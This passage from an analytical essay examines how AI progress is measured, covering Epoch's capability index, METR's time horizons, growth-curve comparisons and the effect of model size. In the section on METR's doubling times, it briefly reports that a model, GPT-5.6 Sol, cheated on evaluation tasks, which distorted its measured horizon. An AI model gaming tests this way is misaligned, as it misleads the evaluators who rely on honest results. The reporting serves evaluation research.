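A model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. Going from 50% to 73% is a one-unit improvement, and so is going from 88% to 95%, although the first gain is 23 percentage points and the second is 7.

Epoch assumes that this conversion has the same form on every benchmark, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues started from a simpler idea, that scores rise in proportion to capability until they reach the floor or ceiling. They used the logistic curve as a smooth version of this, and also tried straight lines cut off at the floor and ceiling. The two versions fit the data almost equally well, as Lewis notes, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.864 and 0.868, so the data do not settle which is right. But with straight lines, going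 from 88% to 95% counts for less than a third as much as going from 50% to 73%.

Even if every benchmark followed the logistic curve perfectly, the ECI could not show whether progress was linear or exponential. Suppose Epoch published e^C instead of C and called it a model's strength. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the odds of a right answer would be the model's strength divided by the benchmark's difficulty, exponentiated in the same way. This rule predicts the same scores as the original formula, so benchmark results could not distinguish the two. But if C rises by one unit a year, strength multiplies by about 2.7 a year. A commenter under Lewis's essay wrote that linear progress on the ECI "is exactly the same as exponential improvements" in this kind of model.

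### How METR builds the time horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the shortest tasks took a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful times. For tasks with no successful attempt, METR's researchers estimated the length.

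An AI agent then tries each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits this curve:

chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and β are fitted to the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50%, so *h* is its time horizon. The slope β shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty, except that METR fits a slope for each model and Epoch fits one for each benchmark. METR also measures difficulty by how long humans take, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

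Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, a steady rise in the number of tasks passed can produce an exponential rise in the horizon. For example, a test might have seven tasks that take people 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 minutes. If successive models pass the shortest 4, 5, 6 and 7 of them, the longest task passed goes from 8 minutes to 16, 32 and 64. METR's tasks have a similar spread, from seconds to many hours. Lewis found that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of tasks passed, and that the horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points.

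The doubling of time horizons, measured in minutes, is still a real finding. If METR had used tasks whose lengths increased in ten-minute steps, the same models would have had roughly the same horizons, but the number of tasks they passed would have grown exponentially. The choice of tasks explains why the raw score rises in a straight line, but not why AI agents can now do work that takes people hours when earlier ones could only do work that takes minutes.

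Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with capability, with an R² of 0.85. Their fitted formula was horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability and the horizon is in minutes. The table applies this formula to some of their capability estimates.

| Model | Estimated capability | Horizon predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
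| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The step from GPT-4o to o1 adds 0.51 units of capability and the step from o1 to GPT-5 adds 0.37, so progress seems to shrink. But when the same steps are measured in minutes, the first adds 39 and the second adds 135, so progress seems to more than triple.

### How firm the minutes are

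Minutes have a true zero and equal units, but a model's time horizon is an estimate that depends on which people are timed. On a set of real coding jobs from METR's own projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If all horizons were too long by the same factor, the growth rate would be unaffected, but other problems affect some models more than others and could change it.

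The estimates depend partly on the task set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged the set in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The success rate matters too. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives METR's first result for that model, which was the highest horizon METR had published at the time, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the model's horizon was only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so even the ranking of models can depend on the success rate chosen.

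METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how a model can do strictly better on the tasks and get a shorter time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours, but it failed some very short tasks. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The logistic curve has a single slope, so failures on short tasks flatten the whole curve and push its midpoint towards longer tasks. Without those failures, a steeper curve fits the data and crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

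By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was warning of a ceiling effect: measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these abilities as getting harder to measure.

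A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans can make it much harder for AI or barely harder, depending on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon can double several times in quick succession within the 2-to-30-minute range without the underlying ability growing any faster.

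### The argument that ability has no interval scale

Lewis's first premise is that claims about speed, such as "exponential" or "hitting a wall", require at least an interval scale. The second is that measuring ability involves two links, one from the score to what the test measures and one from that to what people care about. Both links can be approximate if the claim is only ordinal. For example, someone who beats another person on a maths test is probably better at maths. But a claim about how much better they are requires both links to be almost exact.

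Some human abilities, such as running, meet this standard. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because running speed is nearly what people mean by "fast". But footballing ability has no natural unit for measuring how much better a great footballer is than an ordinary professional. The great footballer doesn't run ten times as fast or kick ten times as hard.

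Lewis then argues that every existing measure of AI fails at one link or the other. Loss, the error that scaling laws predict, is like human reaction time. It has a proper scale, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. The ECI's distances come from the logistic curve. If each benchmark could have its own shape of curve, the scores would only rank the models. If all benchmarks had the same slope, the ECI would have real intervals, but they would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, not the ability the questions are meant to test.

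Lewis also objects that benchmark designers write tests to separate the leading models of the day, so the scale changes along with the models it measures. He suspects this produced part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. As an illustration, he imagines measuring progress by rank. A company that released one excellent model would move up one place, while a company that reached the same level through 100 small upgrades would seem to have made a historic advance. ECI scores correlate with plain rank at about 0.97, but Lewis concedes that this is weak evidence on its own, since any well-spread set of scores would correlate strongly with its ranking.

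His explanation for time horizons has little to do with AI. The time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. Psychological studies broadly support this, since the times people take to answer test questions vary more by multiples than by fixed amounts. A problem that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an hour might take an amateur weeks of study, but few people would conclude that the student has hundreds of times as much mathematical ability. If time depends on difficulty in this way, a model whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon.

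His test case uses METR's figures for two successive versions of Claude, Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 with a horizon of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be 426 minutes, larger than the 293-minute step from nothing to Opus 4.5. One version update would then be a bigger advance than the invention of computers, language models and reasoning models combined. Choosing a different zero or unit would not change which step is larger.

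These numbers depend on the tasks and success threshold used. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' results barely changed. With that figure, the step would be about half as large as all earlier progress. Lewis notes that on the 80% horizon, the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the general point does not depend on one pair of models, because whenever a quantity doubles, the latest doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

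The test case refutes only the idea that minutes *are* ability. It relies on a shared intuition that Opus 4.6 was an ordinary improvement, and someone could reply that intuition is a poor judge of exponential change. Lewis accepts this when he calls the choice between the minutes and their logarithm a matter of interpretive taste. That concession undermines a confident claim that ability grows linearly as much as a confident claim that it grows exponentially.

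### Time is a real unit

One reply is that a time horizon does not need to measure ability in general. Vaintrob is as sceptical as Lewis about most benchmark charts, but makes an exception for "natural" metrics, which estimate a real-world quantity, and counts METR's horizons among them. The length of software task that a model completes half the time is measured in minutes, so the claim that it doubles every few months can be true or false however "ability" is defined. If the claim is true, the growth is exponential in the strict sense.

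According to METR, a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours or do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks are mostly technical, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The task times are closer to what a new hire would need than someone who already knows the project. An agent with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

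A related reply is that longer tasks are worth more. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take over a two-day job might be worth twice as much as one limited to one-day jobs. Lewis finds this reasonable but doubts that the horizon translates so directly into value. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies found that AI's effect on software developers' productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

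Ramez Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using companies' records of their own AI use. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, and he attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. METR has also found weaker results on open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially in November, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The length of tasks that models can complete may be growing exponentially where a program can check the work, but that growth may overstate how fast models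 are becoming useful elsewhere.

### Epoch's case for a linear index

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that in theory a gain of 10 points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the ECI scale. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so Epoch sees no contradiction between the two charts. A commenter under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noted that the index draws on far more, and more varied, data than METR's tasks. The commenter argued that if AI progress really is linear, the ECI is therefore more likely to show a straight line than the logarithm of the horizon is.

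Many users found the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Yet the later jump was possibly twice as large in Ho and colleagues' estimates, and about 30 times as large in minutes of time horizon, according to Lewis. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, and that their estimates for the older models are unreliable because those models have few benchmark results. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave the claim of equal impressiveness with little support. Epoch's current index leaves out models from before 2023, so it no longer shows this comparison.

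Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This finding compares slopes on different parts of one scale, so it is right only if a point at the top is worth the same as a point lower down. The confidence interval does not account for the possibility that these points differ in value. METR acknowledged that the index measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

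Lewis accepts that ability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250, and that people can compare some gaps as well as ranks. Most people would agree, for instance, that the United States differs more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. People can judge in the same way whether a step in AI ability is big or small, but they cannot establish that each step is 1.4 times the last.

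A commenter replied that even temperature was never a simple case. Thermometers based on different physical effects can agree at the two points used to calibrate them and disagree in between, and it isn't obvious that a step from 10 to 100 kelvin is smaller than one from 100 to 1,000. Scientists settled on a scale by improving theory and instruments together. Lewis takes hope from this history, because researchers can test an AI model repeatedly without tiring it and the scaling laws for loss are fairly regular. But early thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas the ECI and the time horizon give curves of different shapes.

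### Money as a measure

Lewis ends by suggesting that economic measures are the least bad option. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is. Economic figures are also easier to interpret. A doubling of unemployment clearly matters, but few people could say whether they should care about an ECI of 300.

Revenue does not measure ability, even though money is a true ratio scale. In Lewis's example, the greatest footballers are only slightly faster or stronger than ordinary professionals but can earn vastly more, because most of the rewards in a competition go to the winners. Similarly, a small lead in ability could bring an AI company a disproportionate share of sales. Subsidised prices and circular investment can also inflate revenue. The effects of AI on employment are still hard to see in the statistics.

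One commenter wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with Lewis. The commenter liked revenue as a measure but noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the output of the rest of the world economy in about three years. For most purposes, Lewis advises asking narrower questions and answering them in their own units. For example, someone who wants to know whether AI is a serious threat to computer security can look at the number of incidents and the price of insurance.

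## Has progress at the frontier been linear, exponential or S-shaped?

AI progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, but researchers can test whether the pace on any one scale has held steady, risen or fallen. On most measures, the pace rose in 2024. Forecasts that progress would soon level off have been inaccurate so far.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The fullest comparison of growth curves is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fits eight curves to each of four measures. Two of the measures are the ECI and the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch's researchers built the other two with formulas like the ECI's. One is a mathematics index based on FrontierMath and several contests, and the other covers WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. In the table, *y* is the measure,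 *t* is time in years and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One constant pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if the data justify it | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises slowly |
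| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises in proportion to the growth so far |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at time *t*₀ |

None of the eight levels off towards a ceiling, so the study could not have found an S-curve.

A curve with more constants can follow past data more closely, so Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation to judge the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error over the next six months. It then added one more data point, refitted the curves, and repeated this through the rest of the data. Epoch also prepared the data in four different ways, partly because a burst of releases can look like faster progress, and checked whether dropping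 a few points would change which curve predicted best.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But on each measure several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. The straight lines imply a steady pace from now on, while the accelerating curves imply that progress will keep speeding up. Epoch also chose which curves to test after the break had happened, and nobody forecasting in mid-2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models.

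The time horizon grows exponentially when its logarithm rises in a straight line, and faster still when the logarithm itself grows exponentially, which is called double-exponential growth. For example, if the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes goes 1, 2, 4, 8, the horizon goes from 2 minutes to 4, 16 and 256. The next value would be 65,536 minutes, or about 45 days. Epoch's best fit for METR's data is less extreme, with one exponential for non-reasoning models and a faster one for reasoning models.

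WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. However, *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into human working time and finds exponential growth on that scale, with a doubling every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

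### From 6 points a year to 14

According to Epoch AI's September 2026 update of its ECI trends, the best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year. This second trend is nearly straight, with all 13 record-setting models within about 2.2 points of the line.

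Scores rose again after those data ended in a summer lull that might have looked like a plateau on its own. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model released by mid-August beat it, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published six days later, put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

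The September and November figures are comparable only if Epoch kept the same scale, which it seems to have done. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, shows the frontier at 174, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet still at 130 and GPT-5 still at 150. Other scores move slightly when Epoch recalculates the index. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, went from 153.99 in an earlier Epoch data set to 153.06 in September.

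From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the frontier rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. That rate overstates the trend because the calculation ends on the day of a new record. A fairer comparison is with Epoch's trend line, which gave 168 when extended to mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that range. GPT-6 Astra was also above the line, which does not reach 169 until December. Two models above the line could be the start of a steeper trend or ordinary scatter.

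METR found in November that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which suggests that the trend has steepened. However, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. The case for a lasting speed-up depends on models that Anthropic has not released. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

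### METR's doubling times

If time horizons had followed one exponential curve since 2019, the doubling time would be about the same whatever starting year was used. METR (2026) published the doubling times below when it enlarged its task set in January. The last column converts them into yearly growth.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger task set | Yearly growth, larger task set |
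|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling time is shorter for each later start date, so the horizon has grown faster than a single exponential. But the later rows are based on few models, and the choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth.

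Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026. The doubling time since 2023 was then 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 104 to 158. The newest horizons were:

| Model | Release | Horizon at 50% success (95% interval) | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
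| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Horizons seem to have doubled in the two months between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but at 80% success Opus 4.6 leads by only four minutes. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. METR (2026) then corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones, lowering some recent figures by up to 20%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

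Mythos Preview looks like a firmer advance because it leads at both success rates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was ahead of trend on coding, with possible reasons including luck and an unusually large increase in Anthropic's training compute. Todd expected it to have a horizon of about 6 hours at 80% success and called that the result to watch. METR's estimate for the early version was about half as long, although its interval reaches 6.7 hours.

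METR's warning about results above 16 hours applies to Mythos Preview. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Cheating by models also makes the results less reliable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The time horizon series is therefore unreliable for the most capable models, where it would be most useful for detecting a plateau.

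### Did newer benchmarks create the 2024 speed-up?

Lewis suspected that newer, sharper tests produced part of the 2024 speed-up. Whether they did depends on how well the ECI's slopes correct for such differences between benchmarks. Few models have informative scores on both old and new tests, so the link between the two rests on little data. If that link is slightly wrong, the newer part of the scale stretches relative to the older part, and steady progress looks like a speed-up.

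The timing gives this suspicion some support. In Epoch's September data, the record for non-reasoning models rose only 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 8.8 points in less than ten months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Reasoning training cannot directly explain a speed-up among models that don't reason before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which looked for a change in pace by date instead of sorting models by type, found that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Sharper benchmarks could produce this pattern, but so could better training data. The early scores are also uncertain. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, which is wide enough to hide much of the earlier progress.

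Benchmark design does not as easily explain the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models released at the same time, because a scale that stretched over time would affect both. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, Epoch's line for reasoning models was 8 points above its line for non-reasoning models, which is more than a year of progress at the older pace.

METR's data provide a partly independent check, because METR ran the models from GPT-4 onwards on one set of tasks and measured difficulty by how long the tasks take people. Growth in the time horizon accelerated in these data too. But in 2024 the best models' horizons crossed most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. Some of the acceleration would therefore have appeared even if ability had risen steadily.

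Growth did not slow once models had passed that easy stretch, as it should have if the stretch were the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later, which works out to a doubling about every 97 days. The Opus result is noisy, but using GPT-5.2 as the endpoint instead still gives about 113 days. Both are much shorter than the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

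WeirdML V2 shows no speed-up, and it is the best evidence for Lewis's position because it is a single benchmark with no newer tests added partway through. Overall, the evidence suggests that progress on coding and mathematics did accelerate, but the claim that it became two to three times as fast is much less well supported.

### The case for stacked S-curves

Growth that looks like a faster exponential can still be the lower half of an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's original time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

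Their simplest fit is a single S-curve in minutes. Its inflection point, where growth stops getting steeper, falls on 6 June 2025, so the curve was already bending towards its ceiling when they wrote. They also propose a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here *base* and *reasoning* each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that answer without a chain of thought. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. In the fitted version, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues argue that more data and larger models drove progress until the cost became prohibitive, and that reasoning training has driven it since. Because the parts multiply, a new technology can keep total growth going while an older one flattens. On this view, exponential progress ends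 when no further breakthrough arrives.

The paper supports this with a proof for a simplified case, a product of evenly spaced S-curves. The product grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. Its percentage growth rate can only fall, because each technology stops adding growth as it flattens. METR's doubling time, however, has become shorter, which means growth has sped up. The fitted formula can allow for that because its reasoning term starts at zero and adds growth when it switches on.

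Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error on the horizons. The last column gives the square root, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
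| Base and reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curves seem to fit best, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the single S-curve to minimize this particular error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where an error of a factor of two counts equally at 4 minutes and at 2 hours. In plain minutes, the error depends almost entirely on the last few models. The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's, so it should be able to fit about as well. It did far worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on tasks instead of to the horizons. All the errors are also in-sample, meaning that they measure how well each curve matches the data used to fit it, a problem Epoch's cross-validation was designed to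 avoid.

Another reason METR rejects S-curve fits is that small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling when the data cover only the steep early part of the curve.

### How the predicted plateau has fared

Newer models have already passed the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, here June 2025. The longest horizons were then roughly 95 to 110 minutes, which puts the ceiling near three and a half hours. Seven weeks before the paper came out, METR had listed Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the same tasks, though with a very wide interval. By April 2026, the early Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was more than twice the ceiling.

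The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and only then flattens. But the forecast already looks too low. Extending a seven-month doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a horizon of about six and a half hours by July, and Mythos Preview had far exceeded that in April. There are no reliable horizons since then to compare with the forecast, but the ECI kept rising, by 11.5 points from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November. At the rate Epoch gave when it launched the index, 5 points per doubling, that would be about two more doublings of the horizon.

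Base ability does not seem to have flattened either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without a chain of thought, the condition Ge and colleagues' base term describes, and puts its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team's earlier median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the lowest plausible value, 8 minutes, is ahead of that forecast.

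Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. Their dates were wrong, but that doesn't refute their broader idea that a series of S-curves can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving. The use of AI in AI research could be the start of the next one. According to Infobae, METR's November report attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, though METR considers that figure very uncertain.

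### Release date is not model size

All these trends plot ability against release date, not size, and a newer model can outscore a much larger, older one. In Epoch's data, Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters, scored 129 in July 2024, while Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with 35 billion, scored 145 in April 2026. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is also not simply a matter of scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

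The trends are also based largely on programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in those fields, which makes models' ability in them easy to test and to improve through reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, which includes most writing and design.

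## How much of the improvement comes from size itself?

Developers usually change the number of parameters, the training text, the training methods and the time the model spends thinking from one flagship model to the next, and they rarely publish how much they changed each one. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, 12 points above GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably built GPT-5 on a smaller model and used less compute to train it.

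Comparing models within a family shows the effect of size more clearly, because the developer trains several sizes by similar methods and releases them together. GPT-4.5 is also informative, because OpenAI presented it as the result of deliberately increasing pretraining.

### One family, several sizes

Ho and colleagues treat the models within each generation of Llama, Meta's series of open models, as trained with the same algorithms and data. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 for two Llama generations and for Qwen 3.5, a recent open family from Alibaba. The last column gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in size, which is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the size ratio. For example, 405 billion parameters is 5.8 times 70 billion, and the logarithm of 5.8 is 0.76, so a gain of 3.5 points becomes 4.6 points per tenfold increase.

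| Model | Parameters | ECI | 90% interval | Points per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | 7 billion | 98.4 | 89.3–105.2 | |
| | 70 billion | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 8 billion | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 | |
| | 70 billion | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 | 11 |
| | 405 billion | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 (February 2026) | 35 billion | 144.0 | 140.9–146.0 | |
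| | 397 billion | 147.2 | 145.1–148.2 | 3 |

Larger models score higher, but their scores don't rise anywhere near exponentially with size. In Llama 3.1, the first 62 billion extra parameters came with a gain of 10.1 points on the ECI, and the next 335 billion with only 3.5. If the score rose linearly with the number of parameters, the second step would have added about 55 points, and an exponential rise would have added even more.

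Measuring ability by time horizon, in minutes, instead of ECI points makes little difference here. When Epoch launched the index, it gave a rate of 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters, an almost 9-fold increase, would multiply the time horizon by about 4. Going from 70 to 405 billion, an almost 6-fold increase, would multiply it by about 1.6. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that the time horizon grows more slowly than size, so it isn't exponential in size either.

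Six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba released in September 2024, allow a comparison in finer steps. Between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the ECI rose by 32 points per tenfold increase in size. That rate fell to 16, 15, 11 and then 9 over the following steps, the last of which was from 14 to 32 billion. A logarithmic relationship, like the one Altman described, would keep the rate constant, so improvement on the ECI from size alone seems to be somewhat slower than logarithmic. The gains shrink at roughly the same rate as the size term in the Chinchilla law, the part that excludes any benefit from more training text.

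The intervals are too wide to put much trust in any single rate. Those of the two larger Llama 3.1 models overlap between 124.7 and 127.3, and that of the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder runs from 63 to 99. The drop from 11 points to 5 could therefore be partly noise. Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ in ability, because an error in Epoch's estimate of a benchmark's difficulty can push both scores the same way. In some families, a smaller model even scored higher than a larger one. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored a point above the 34-billion one, and in July 2026 Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 1.4 points above the full-sized Inkling.

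Both Qwen 3.5 models are mixtures of experts, with 3 billion and 17 billion active parameters, so the gain is 3 points per tenfold increase in total size but 4 per tenfold increase in active size. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. If Alibaba did this, part of the small model's score comes from a larger model, and the gap between the two scores understates the effect of size.

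Models of equal size can also differ widely. LLaMA-13B and Cerebras-GPT-13B came out within four weeks of each other in early 2023, and Epoch scores them at 99.9 and 82.3. That gap is larger than the one between the smallest and largest Llama 2. Later training also matters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 2 points more than Llama 3.1 of the same size had five months earlier. That is over half of what Meta gained by going from 70 to 405 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had come out nine months earlier.

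### GPT-4.5 as a test of scaling pretraining
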